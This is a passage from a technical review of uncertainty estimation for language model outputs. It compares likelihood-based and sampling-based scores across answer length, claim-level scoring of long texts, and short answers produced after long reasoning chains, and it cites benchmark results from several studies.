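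The same arithmetic explains why a sentence's probability is so low even when the model is sure of its meaning. If each of A's ten wording positions had only two possible tokens, with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, the model could express the same fact in 1,024 ways. The most likely wording would hold 11% of the fact's probability, and two random samples would use identical wording only 2% of the time. (Samples of TriviaQA answers also repeated each other less often as the answers got longer.)

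Sampling can avoid this problem because different wordings can state the same fact. If every alternative wording keeps the fact, about 5% of samples would contradict A and about 50% would contradict B, which correctly ranks A as less uncertain than B. This advantage depends on a similarity model that can detect when two different sentences state the same fact.

### Where the scores cross

The LM-Polygraph benchmark by Vashurin and colleagues gives each score's PRR by output length, pooled over seven datasets and the two base models. Each length range contains roughly the same number of outputs.

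| Characters in the output | MSP | Predictive entropy | Semantic entropy | Degree-matrix score, entailment | Degree-matrix score, word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| 3–6 | 0.62 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| 7–24 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 25–85 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 86–138 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| 139–210 | 0.38 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
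| 211–1,000 | 0.26 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.63 | 0.55 |

The entailment-based degree-matrix score starts to outperform MSP when answers reach about seven characters, and semantic entropy does so at about 25. "Canberra" has eight characters, which is past the first of these lengths, and "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has 37, which is past both. Predictive entropy, which like MSP treats different wordings as different answers, doesn't outperform MSP until answers reach 86 characters.

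MSP's PRR falls from 0.71 on the shortest outputs to 0.26 on the longest, while the degree-matrix score's PRR is almost the same on both. The crossovers therefore happen mainly because MSP gets worse.

Two other scores in the benchmark are designed to remove the effect of wording using only a single answer. TokenSAR gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for the meaning, but its results stay within 0.01 of perplexity's at every length. Claim-conditioned probability, which checks whether the model's alternative tokens would change the meaning, does better, scoring 0.50 against MSP's 0.38 at 139–210 characters and 0.36 against 0.26 on the longest outputs. Filtering out wording without drawing samples therefore helps somewhat, but it closes less than half of the gap between MSP and the degree-matrix score.

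### What else changes with length

In the LM-Polygraph table, the task changes along with the output length, so we can't tell from it whether length itself causes the decline. The shortest outputs are mostly answers to questions, while the longest are mostly translations, news summaries and worked solutions to maths problems. On the summaries, most probability-based scores performed at or below random, perhaps as much because summaries are hard to judge as because they are long. On the maths problems, MSP outperformed the entropy scores for Mistral, despite the long solutions.

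Pooling the tasks also means that a range such as 25–85 characters mixes outputs from several datasets. An uncertainty score can then perform better simply by rating answers from an easy dataset as more certain than answers from a hard one, which doesn't help someone who wants to find the errors within one task.

The way outputs are graded may also favour the degree-matrix score. The figures in the table use AlignScore, which, like an entailment model, measures whether one text supports another. On translation, the entailment-based scores clearly did best under AlignScore. Under COMET, a model trained to rate translations, no method won clearly, and simple probability-based scores were best for Mistral. But the similarity between AlignScore and entailment models can't explain why the word-overlap version of the degree-matrix score beats MSP by 0.29 on the longest outputs, because that version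 uses no entailment model.

Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and neither was instruction-tuned. Ou and colleagues tested newer Qwen3 and Llama 3.2 models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. MSP ranked behind only two consistency scores on average across trivia, maths and programming. Programs are long, so length doesn't seem to make likelihood unreliable on every task, but this average doesn't separate short outputs from long ones.

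### The same questions answered in full sentences

The G-NLL study keeps the task the same while varying answer length. Aichberger and colleagues had each model answer the questions from TriviaQA, NQ-Open and SVAMP once with a short phrase and once with a full sentence, and the same judge marked both. The table gives the AUROCs for the full-sentence answers, averaged over the three datasets. Discrete semantic entropy was the best of the five entropy scores for every model. An asterisk means G-NLL was significantly better than discrete semantic entropy.

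| Model | G-NLL | G-NLL divided by length | Semantic entropy | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B, base | 0.649* | 0.532 | 0.545 | 0.600 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, instruction-tuned | 0.615 | 0.542 | 0.599 | 0.609 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, base | 0.649* | 0.529 | 0.558 | 0.571 |
| Llama-3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.562 | 0.539 | 0.568 | 0.600 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B, base | 0.612 | 0.576 | 0.574 | 0.624 |
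| Falcon Mamba 7B, instruction-tuned | 0.615 | 0.562 | 0.597 | 0.629 |

With sentence answers, G-NLL leads on three of the six models. Its average AUROC falls to 0.617, from 0.720 on the judge-marked phrases. Semantic entropy falls further, from 0.701 to 0.574, and discrete semantic entropy falls by about as much as G-NLL. Moving to sentences therefore hurt G-NLL no more than it hurt these rivals, contrary to what the wording example would suggest.

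But G-NLL's three wins were over weak competitors. All the entropy scores and G-NLL lie between about 0.53 and 0.65, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. On NQ-Open, no score reached 0.59 for any model, and several fell below 0.5. On TriviaQA, G-NLL reached about 0.70 for four of the six models. Much of its apparent strength on sentences therefore comes from TriviaQA, which also suited it best on phrases.

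G-NLL looks slightly better when measured by accuracy on the 80% of questions that the system is most certain about. With a second version of the judge, it gave the highest accuracy on sentence-length answers for five of the six models, by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points.

Beam search made negative log-probability a worse uncertainty score for sentence-length answers. When the system wrote its answers using beam search with five beams, and the judge marked those answers, the score's AUROC was 0.028 to 0.058 lower than with greedy decoding on all six models. Beam search had changed little on short phrases. This fits the wording problem, because in a sentence the search can raise the probability by finding smoother wording, which is unrelated to whether the fact is correct.

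### How both results can hold

In the LM-Polygraph table, semantic entropy does much better than likelihood on longer outputs, while in the G-NLL study likelihood does as well or better. One likely reason is that the two studies treat length differently. The LM-Polygraph table compares outputs of similar length, so MSP gains little from penalising long ones. The G-NLL study compares all of a model's sentences with each other, so penalising length helps if longer sentences are more often wrong.

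The column for G-NLL divided by length supports this explanation. G-NLL's two significant leads are on the base Llama models, where dividing by length lowers its AUROCs from 0.649 to 0.532 and 0.529, well below discrete semantic entropy. Aichberger and colleagues instead attribute the drop to averaging, which dilutes the few improbable tokens that reveal an error. Both explanations depend on answers varying in length, since dividing every score by the same number can't change their ranking.

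*UMAS* (2026), which studies systems of several cooperating language models, measured how much of a score's success can come from length. Across 20 settings, output length alone had an average AUROC of 0.663, which fell to 0.560 when the comparison was restricted to outputs in the same quarter of the length distribution. Most of length's predictive power therefore disappears in a comparison like the one in the LM-Polygraph table.

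The result also depends on which scores likelihood is compared with. The widest gaps in the LM-Polygraph table are between MSP and the degree-matrix score, which is a consistency score, and the G-NLL study included no scores of that kind. Its results therefore show that likelihood does at least as well as the entropies on sentences, but not that it does as well as sampling methods in general.

Semantic entropy also has problems with sentences. *Beyond Semantic Entropy* (2025) reports that the number of meaning clusters rises strongly with response length, and that newer models tend to write longer responses than older ones. If all ten samples fall into separate clusters, discrete semantic entropy is ln 10, or 2.303 nats, whether the samples disagree about everything or only about a detail. The degree-matrix score uses graded similarities, so it can still differ between these two cases. This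 may explain why it scores 0.63 on the longest outputs in the LM-Polygraph table, while semantic entropy scores only 0.44.

Ordinary semantic entropy also picks up some noise from wording, because it weights each cluster by the probabilities of its strings. Suppose a model is evenly split between two cities and produces one sentence for each. If the wording has probability 0.349 in one sentence and 0.107 in the other, the rescaled cluster probabilities are 0.76 and 0.24, whereas counting the samples would correctly give 0.50 each. In the G-NLL study, discrete semantic entropy, which counts samples, beat the ordinary version on sentences for all six models.

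These explanations don't fully resolve the conflict. The G-NLL study follows the set-up of Farquhar and colleagues, whose sentence answers averaged 96 characters. In the LM-Polygraph table, semantic entropy leads MSP by 0.18 at that length, but most outputs of that length are probably translations and summaries. Answers to trivia questions seem to behave differently from other texts of the same length, so the crossover at 25 characters shouldn't serve as a general rule.

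### What dividing by length repairs and breaks

Dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens makes answers of different lengths comparable. If every token has probability 0.9, a five-token answer has a sequence probability of 0.59 and a twenty-token answer has 0.12, but both have a perplexity of 1.11.

Dividing by length can also make a doubtful fact look more certain when the words around it are predictable. A one-token answer with probability 0.5 has a perplexity of 2.00. Adding ten wording tokens with probability 0.99 each lowers the perplexity to 1.07, although the fact is just as doubtful. Sentences A and B stay in the wrong order, with perplexities of 1.23 and 1.17, because both have eleven tokens.

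*UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) measured these effects on translations, summaries and maths solutions, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. MSP's uncertainty scores rise with length, while perplexity and mean token entropy fall, so dividing by length overcorrects. LM-Polygraph's results show that this hurts perplexity on longer answers. Perplexity is slightly ahead of MSP at 7–24 characters (a PRR of 0.71 against 0.67) but behind it at 86–138 characters (0.41 against 0.54).

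Their remedy is to fit a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score from the length, and then use the difference between the actual and the predicted score:

$$u_{\text{corrected}}(y) = u(y) - (\alpha |y| + \beta)$$

Here $|y|$ is the length of the answer, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ come from fitting the line to a set of ungraded model outputs. Subtracting this line suits translation, where quality hardly depends on length. In maths, accuracy falls as solutions get longer, so removing the whole trend would discard useful information. The method therefore fits a second line that predicts quality from length and uses it to restore the real trend. This step requires graded examples. Vashurin and colleagues report that the correction improves even scores that already divide by length. Like perplexity, though, it can't reorder A and B, because it subtracts the same amount from two answers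 of equal length.

Whether to control for answer length depends on the purpose. A system that only has to catch errors can use any signal that works, including length. A researcher who wants to know whether a score measures uncertainty has to control for the shared dependence on length that *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns about. Braun, Loose and colleagues (2026) serve both purposes in *U-Space* by reporting results with and without such a control.

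### Lengthening the answer and keeping the question

The most informative recent experiment on answer length tested models that answer questions about images. In *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs*, Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues (2026) tested twelve open-weight models from the InternVL and QwenVL families, ranging from 2 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each of the 218 questions in the MM-Vet benchmark twice, first requesting a concise answer and then a complete response. Other datasets supplied multiple-choice questions, questions that require a sentence, and more questions with long answers. A language model judged the answers, and the table gives AUROCs averaged over the twelve models.

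| Score | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| Model's judgement of its own answer | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |

Token entropy performs about as well as the sampling methods on short answers but much worse on long ones. On sentences, it matches semantic entropy, as likelihood roughly did in the G-NLL study. Kernel language entropy, which like the degree-matrix score uses graded similarities, outperforms both token entropy and semantic entropy at every length.

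The evidence about sequence probability is indirect because Seifi and colleagues used the highest or average token value instead of multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer. They do report that versions based on negative log-probability behaved much like the entropies. The short-answer column also includes two multiple-choice datasets, and the long-answer column includes a dataset of only 60 questions.

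On the repeated MM-Vet questions, ten concise answers fell into 5.6 meaning clusters on average and ten complete responses into 5.5, so asking for more words did not make the models' answers more varied in meaning. The link between answer length and number of clusters in *Beyond Semantic Entropy* may therefore come partly from the kinds of question that lead to long answers. When the prompt allowed the models to answer "UNKNOWN", they did so on 16.8% of the questions when asked for concise answers and 3.3% when asked for complete ones.

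A low temperature can make token-based scores look worse than they are. In a study by Seifi and colleagues, the models wrote their answers at a temperature of 0.1, which pushes most token probabilities close to 0 or 1. On short answers, the highest token entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 when measured from that run, compared with 0.75 from a second run at a temperature of 1.

For text models, *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* also asked for both brief answers and complete sentences on TriviaQA, but it didn't include consistency scores. Neither it nor the G-NLL study compares sequence probability with a degree-matrix score on the same questions at both lengths, so nobody has yet measured the first crossover on a fixed task.

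Seifi and colleagues used their findings to create a rule that chooses the score by answer length. The rule uses the highest token entropy for answers of up to five words. For longer answers, it shows the model its own answer and uses the probability the model assigns to "True". The rule reached AUROCs of 0.76, 0.72 and 0.73 on short, sentence-length and long answers, each within 0.01 of the best single score. It takes two runs of the model per question, compared with eleven for kernel language entropy. The probability of "True" also works better as a score in larger models. In models with at least 26 billion parameters, it reached 0.76 on long answers, compared with 0.72 for kernel language entropy, so the best replacement for likelihood on long answers may not need repeated sampling in larger models.

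## Outputs with several claims, and short answers after long reasoning

A short biography can contain twenty claims. If each is 95% likely to be right and the errors are independent, all twenty are right only $0.95^{20}$ = 36% of the time. A perfect score for the whole text would therefore rate most such biographies as probably wrong, although they average one error each. Readers also couldn't tell from the score which claim to check. Marking the whole text as right or wrong is no more useful, since one false date counts the same as twenty invented claims.

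Whole-text sampling scores have the same fault. If a newly sampled biography repeats each of the twenty claims with probability 0.95, only 36% of new samples repeat all twenty. Two biographies that mention different facts don't entail each other, so semantic entropy counts them as different answers even if both are true. The degree-matrix score accounts for partial agreement, but it still reduces twenty claims to one number.

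The usual repair is to split the text into claims, typically with a second language model, and give each claim its own score.

### Scoring a claim from its tokens

The simplest claim-level score keeps only the tokens that express the claim. In the LM-Polygraph benchmark, Vashurin and colleagues adapt MSP by multiplying the probabilities of those tokens alone:

$$p(C) = \prod_{t \in C} p(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

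Here $C$ is the set of token positions that belong to the claim. The other nineteen claims no longer lower the score, but the claim's own wording still does. Take the claim "Construction of Canberra began in 1913", with invented probabilities, and suppose that the model was in doubt at only two tokens:

| Position | Likely tokens | Probability of the chosen token | Share that keeps the meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
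| Verb | "began" 0.60, "started" 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Date | "1913" 0.40, "March" 0.50, "1920" 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| Product | | 0.24 | 0.80 |

Claim-conditioned probability produces the last column. At each position, it takes the model's most likely tokens, swaps each one into the claim, and uses an entailment model to check what happens to the meaning. "Started" means the same as "began", so its probability counts in the claim's favour. "1920" contradicts the claim and counts against it. "March" does neither, because it would begin a different kind of statement about the date, so the method ignores it. The confidence for a token is then

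$$\frac{P_{\text{same}}}{P_{\text{same}} + P_{\text{contradicting}}}$$

which is 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.10) = 0.80 for the date. Multiplying over the claim's tokens gives 0.80, compared with 0.24 for plain probability. The method needs no further samples, though it does need many entailment checks.

Both scores depend on the text before the claim. Vashurin and colleagues point out that a false claim early in a text can cause more false claims later. If a model wrongly writes that construction began in 1931, it may be very confident in a wrong opening date that fits. The token probabilities would be high because the second date is consistent with the first, which is not evidence that either is true.

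To test claim-level scores, Vashurin and colleagues had instruction-tuned models write biographies of 100 people in each of several languages. GPT-4 labeled the claims as supported or unsupported. Its labels matched manual ones for 98% of a small English sample and 89% of the samples in the other languages. Each row of the table shows AUROC for 1,031 to 3,104 claims.

| Language and model | MSP within the claim | Perplexity | Claim-conditioned probability | Model's judgement of the claim |
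|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Mistral 7B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| English, Jais 13B | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Arabic, Jais 13B | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Russian, Vikhr 7B | 0.59 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Chinese, Yi 6B | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.61 |

Claim-conditioned probability beats MSP in every row, by 0.03 to 0.13. Reported errors are as large as 0.04, so the smallest leads could be due to chance, but the pattern across rows is fairly convincing. The two methods were much closer on short answers, perhaps because a claim within a passage can be worded in many more ways than a bare name. Even the better method's AUROC of 0.74 is modest, since it means the method ranks about one in four pairs of a supported and an unsupported claim in the wrong order.

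The comparison includes no sampling scores. Vashurin and colleagues argue that these can't work on claims, because a newly sampled biography may differ so much from the first that it never mentions the claim.

### Checking claims against other samples

That argument is too strong, since a score can compare one claim with a whole sampled text. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, sort the available methods into families, and the simplest family does exactly this. For a claim $s$ and $m$ sampled texts $y_1, \dots, y_m$, the confidence is

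$$c(s) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} p_{\text{entail}}(y_j, s)$$

where $p_{\text{entail}}(y_j, s)$ is the entailment model's probability that the text supports the claim.

This formula is awkward to apply to texts that don't mention the claim. Suppose that six of ten further texts about Canberra give 1913 as the year construction began, one gives 1920 and three don't discuss it. The average entailment is about 0.6, because the three omissions lower the score as much as contradictions would. A variant that measures the absence of contradiction gives about 0.9, because it counts the omissions as agreement. Neither treatment is obviously right, since a model may leave out a fact because it is unsure of it or because the fact is dull.

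The more elaborate methods also split the sampled texts into claims. Some match each original claim with its closest counterpart in every sample. Others build a network linking claims to the texts that support them, and score each claim by how central it is in that network. Bouchard and colleagues report that simply comparing a claim with whole texts works at least as well as these methods. They also find that scoring claims generally works better than scoring sentences, which often contain several claims. Their study covers only methods that don't use token probabilities, so it doesn't show whether sampling beats claim-conditioned probability.

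### Turning a claim into a short question

Another fix is to turn the claims in a long text into short-answer questions, which recreates the conditions in which short-answer scores work well. Farquhar and colleagues had a language model write questions that each claim would answer, sampled new answers, and computed semantic entropy over them. The claim about Canberra becomes "When did construction of Canberra begin?", which the model can answer with "1913". This answer has few possible wordings, and the model generates it without the original text in its context, so an earlier mistake in that text can no longer make the answer look certain.

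Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, tested how well this works for a wide range of existing scores. They compared three ways of applying a short-answer score to a claim:

1. Keep the original request, such as "Who is George Orwell?", and treat the claim as the answer to it.
2. Write a specific question for the claim, and treat the claim as the answer to that question.
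3. Write a specific question, let the model answer it afresh, and score the new answer. If the new answer disagrees with the claim, the claim gets the highest possible uncertainty.

The experiments used Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o-mini, with 50 questions from each of two datasets, one of biographies and one covering 38 topics. An automatic fact-checking procedure marked the claims. The third approach generally did best and the first did worst. The first measures how likely a model is to respond to a broad request with one particular sentence, which depends far more on which facts the model mentions than on which facts it has learned. The second has a milder form of the same problem, because the model didn't write the claim in reply to the new question. For example, a full sentence can be an improbable reply to a question whose answer is a year.

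Writing five questions per claim and averaging the scores helped in nearly all cases, but PRR was still clearly lower than on TriviaQA, where the best single score reached 0.78 with Llama and 0.77 with GPT-4o-mini. Some of the loss probably comes from the extra steps, because the model that splits the text into claims can misread it, and a generated question can be vague or have several right answers. The simplest likelihood score in the study was the average log-probability per token, so the results don't show how well plain sequence probability would work on the generated questions.

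The questions also multiply the computation. Twenty claims with five questions each make 100 questions. A likelihood score needs 100 short answers, whereas a score based on ten extra samples per question needs 1,100. If the two scores predict errors about equally well on such questions, as they often do on ordinary short questions, this difference in computation matters most here. Comparing the claims with ten more biographies avoids the questions but requires generating ten long texts and running 200 entailment checks.

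### Long scientific answers

Splitting a text into claims works less well when the text is an argument. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, tried it on worked answers to science questions and often got tens or even hundreds of trivial claims per answer. They dropped the approach and scored whole responses with four methods:

- confidence that the model states as a number after answering;
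- the probability the model gives to "True" when asked about its own answer;
- claim-conditioned probability, multiplied over the whole response;
- answer consistency, the share of ten sampled responses that reach the same final answer.

The questions came from seven datasets and ranged from school arithmetic to graduate-level science. MMLU, ARC, SciQ and GPQA are multiple-choice, while GSM8K, SVAMP and SciBench require a number. For the multiple-choice sets, each model reasoned separately about whether each option was correct. Twelve instruction-tuned and reasoning models produced 685,000 responses, with average lengths from 286 tokens on SVAMP to 2,403 on GPQA.

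Only answer consistency gave confidence values that matched how often the answers were right. The stated confidences clustered on a few high numbers, and the probabilities of "True" were mostly near 1. Claim-conditioned probability instead gave scores that were too low, because multiplying over thousands of tokens drives the result towards zero. Even if every token has a confidence of 0.999, a response of 2,400 tokens scores only 0.09. A single mistake by the entailment model can also ruin the whole product. This doesn't conflict with the method's good results on biographies, where each product covered only one claim.

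These results concern calibration, while most of the evidence for sequence probability concerns ranking. Expected calibration error (ECE), a common measure of calibration, groups answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the number of answers in the bin. Suppose a score gives every right answer 0.0009 and every wrong answer 0.0003. Its AUROC is a perfect 1, but its calibration is very poor. If a model is right 70% of the time and a score gives every answer 0.70, the ECE is zero, but the AUROC is only 0.5 because every answer has the same score.

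Müller and colleagues deliberately evaluated calibration rather than AUROC, and plain sequence probability wasn't among the four methods they tested. Their study is therefore strong evidence that agreement between final answers gives usable confidence percentages after long reasoning, but weaker evidence about which score best identifies errors.

### One chain and the average over chains

In many of these tasks, the model writes hundreds or thousands of tokens of reasoning, but only a very short final answer, such as "B" or "42", is marked. A system can easily read off the probability of the final token, but that probability is conditional on the reasoning before it. It therefore measures something different from the probability of a short answer given without reasoning, which is the setting where sequence probability does well.

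Let $r$ be the chain of reasoning and $a$ the final answer. The quantity that predicts errors on ordinary short answers is the model's probability of the answer given only the question. As Li and colleagues write it, this is an average over every chain the model might produce:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(a \mid r, x)\, p(r \mid x)$$

The token probability of an answer at the end of one response is only $p(a \mid r, x)$, where $r$ is the reasoning chain sampled for that response. Without reasoning there is no $r$, so this probability equals $p(a \mid x)$.

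Suppose a model produces five chains for one question. Three end in A and two end in B, and each gives its own answer a probability of 0.99 and the other answer 0.01. A system that reads only the first chain reports 0.99, whichever answer it reached. Averaging over all five gives

$$\frac{3 \times 0.99 + 2 \times 0.01}{5} = 0.598$$

for A, and 0.402 for B. The model's uncertainty is almost entirely about which chain it will write, and hardly any is left when it reaches the answer.

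Counting the final answers gives 0.60, practically the same as the average, so the token probabilities add nothing once each chain strongly favors one answer. With five chains, the count has a standard error of 0.22, but this rough estimate is still far more useful than a precise reading of 0.99. For short answers without reasoning, sampling only approximated a probability the model had already computed, but after reasoning nobody can compute that probability exactly. *Recurrent Confidence Chain* (2026) also treats the weighted average over all reasoning paths as the ideal and notes that the number of paths grows exponentially with length.

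A score computed from several samples can still miss disagreement between them if it never compares their answers. When applied only to the final answers, the usual estimate of predictive entropy averages the negative log-probability of each answer given its own chain. For the five chains above, this gives −ln 0.99 = 0.01 nats, which would suggest near certainty, whereas the entropy of a 60–40 split is 0.67 nats.

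### What reasoning does to the ranking

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, measured the effect on models that answer questions about images. They ran the instruction-tuned Qwen3-VL 8B with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and the "Thinking" version, which was trained to reason. All likelihood scores covered only the final answer's tokens. Consistency was the share of ten samples that agreed with the majority. The table shows PRR.

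| Dataset | MSP, no reasoning | MSP, prompted reasoning | MSP, Thinking model | Consistency, no reasoning | Consistency, prompted reasoning | Consistency, Thinking model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista (maths with figures) | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| OK-VQA (general knowledge) | 0.525 | 0.241 | 0.110 | 0.436 | 0.478 | 0.502 |
| MMMU-Pro-Vision (expert exams) | 0.450 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.107 | 0.434 | 0.455 |
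| Oxford-IIIT Pet (breeds) | 0.710 | 0.231 | 0.120 | 0.525 | 0.264 | 0.223 |

MSP beats consistency on all four datasets without reasoning, but loses to it on all four with either kind of reasoning. On MathVista, the Thinking model is more accurate than the plain one (80% against 64%), but its MSP ranks errors no better than chance.

Consistency isn't as robust as the paper suggests. On the pet breeds, its PRR falls by about half, and reasoning doesn't make the model more accurate. On the expert exams with the Thinking model, an entropy score based on answer probabilities reached 0.556, ahead of consistency at 0.455. But the reversal between MSP and consistency is large on MathVista and OK-VQA, and Welch and colleagues report the same trends for Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3 9B and Qwen3-VL 32B.

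Their explanation is that the reasoning chain already contains the answer before the model formally states it. Once the chain includes "so the length must be 3 inches", the final "3" is easy to predict whether or not it is right. The length of the reasoning doesn't seem to cause the high confidence, since longer chains tended to have lower confidence. Answers that the chain mentioned more often had higher probabilities, even among wrong answers.

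A masking experiment supports this. Welch and colleagues took 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which the predicted answer appeared in the chain, replaced every exact mention with a mask marker, and recomputed the probability of the same answer. The PRR of MSP rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 it had without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The answers didn't change, so accuracy can't explain the gain. The test is harder to interpret on MathVista, where masking random tokens made the ranking much worse, probably because it destroyed steps in the calculation.

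Welch and colleagues also show that reasoning raises confidence by about the same average amount for right and wrong answers. That average rise alone can't explain the worse ranking, because raising every answer's score equally would leave the order unchanged, as would an equal wording penalty on every question. The ranking gets worse because the rise varies from question to question for reasons unrelated to correctness, such as how often the chain repeats its answer. Scores also crowd near 1, which leaves less room for differences between right and wrong answers.

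Not all reasoning models behave this way. In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues had models choose a letter on multiple-choice questions and read off its probability. The gpt-oss and Magistral models committed to one option early in the chain, and their probabilities collapsed towards certainty. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 models weighed several options as they reasoned. Their probabilities stayed more spread out and were calibrated about as well as those of base models, or better. Müller and colleagues suspect that differences in training explain the split, but they couldn't test this.

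### Approximating the average from a single chain

Sampling whole chains takes a lot of compute. The reasoning models in the study by Müller and colleagues averaged 4,194 tokens per GPQA response, so ten extra samples require about 42,000 tokens, compared with 40 for ten extra four-token answers. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to get a better uncertainty score from one chain.

Li and colleagues propose a method called UQAC, which builds an "attention chain". Attention weights show how strongly a model draws on each earlier token when it predicts the next one. The method works backwards:

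1. Start from the tokens of the final answer and pick up to three earlier tokens that received the most attention.
2. Repeat the search from those tokens until it finds no new ones in the reasoning. The result is typically less than a tenth of the response.
3. Keep at most ten of these tokens, choosing those whose internal representations are most similar to the answer's.
4. Replace one kept token at a time with any alternative whose probability exceeds 0.01. This yields about seven versions of the short chain, including the original.
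5. Add up the joint probabilities of the answer and the kept tokens over all versions.

The sum approximates $p(a \mid x)$ with a few short, parallel runs. But changing one token at a time produces only small variations on a single chain. If answers A and B come from quite different approaches to a problem, varying a chain that ends in A is unlikely to produce B.

Li and colleagues tested nine instruction-tuned models of 1 to 9 billion parameters on GSM8K, MATH (competition problems) and BBH (hard logic, maths and common-sense tasks). Their comparison includes self-consistency, which they compute by averaging the answer probability over five sampled responses, as in the five-chain example.

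| Score | GSM8K, AUROC | MATH, AUROC | BBH, AUROC | GSM8K, ECE | MATH, ECE | BBH, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer, given one chain | 0.607 | 0.739 | 0.661 | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.381 |
| Whole response, with reasoning | 0.667 | 0.790 | 0.636 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.453 |
| UQAC | 0.613 | 0.695 | 0.667 | 0.336 | 0.258 | 0.242 |
| Self-consistency, five samples | 0.664 | 0.795 | 0.795 | 0.289 | 0.158 | 0.316 |

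UQAC corrects much of the overconfidence in the answer probability, lowering its calibration error by 0.14 to 0.18. But it barely changes how well the probability ranks correct answers above wrong ones on GSM8K and BBH, and it makes the ranking worse on MATH. Self-consistency ranks answers better than the one-chain probability on all three datasets. Its average on GSM8K would be higher without Gemma 2 2B, for which it scored 0.39, worse than guessing.

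The ECE figures look worse than they would in ordinary use because Li and colleagues balanced each test set so that half the answers were right. On such a set, a score that is always 1 or always 0 has an ECE of 0.50. The probability of the answer given one chain stays close to 1, and the probability of the whole response stays close to 0.

The probability of the whole response ranked answers surprisingly well on GSM8K and MATH because wrong solutions were longer. This advantage disappeared on BBH, where the prompt examples kept responses closer in length.

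The one-chain probability reached an AUROC of 0.739 on MATH despite an ECE of 0.437. Scores crowded near 1 can therefore still help separate correct answers from incorrect ones, because 0.9999 still ranks above 0.99. Müller and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that a model whose probabilities have collapsed has lost any signal for telling answers apart. The amount of signal that remains seems to depend on the model and the task, and the small text models in this test kept more of it than the Thinking model did on MathVista.

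Two papers from September 2026 target a different quantity instead of approximating the average. *Probability is Not Enough* (2026) separates uncertainty about a question, before any chain exists, from uncertainty about an answer given the chain that led to it. The second concerns how likely the answer is to be right given that reasoning, which is not the same as the model's probability of writing the answer at the end. *ChainUQ* (2026) applies a similar idea by training one component to score the conclusion from the model's internal states and another to adjust that score for the consistency of the reasoning. It needs only one sampled chain. In the five-chain example, a good score of this kind could fall well below 0.60 for a chain that reached A through an arithmetic slip and rise above 0.60 for a chain whose steps were sound.
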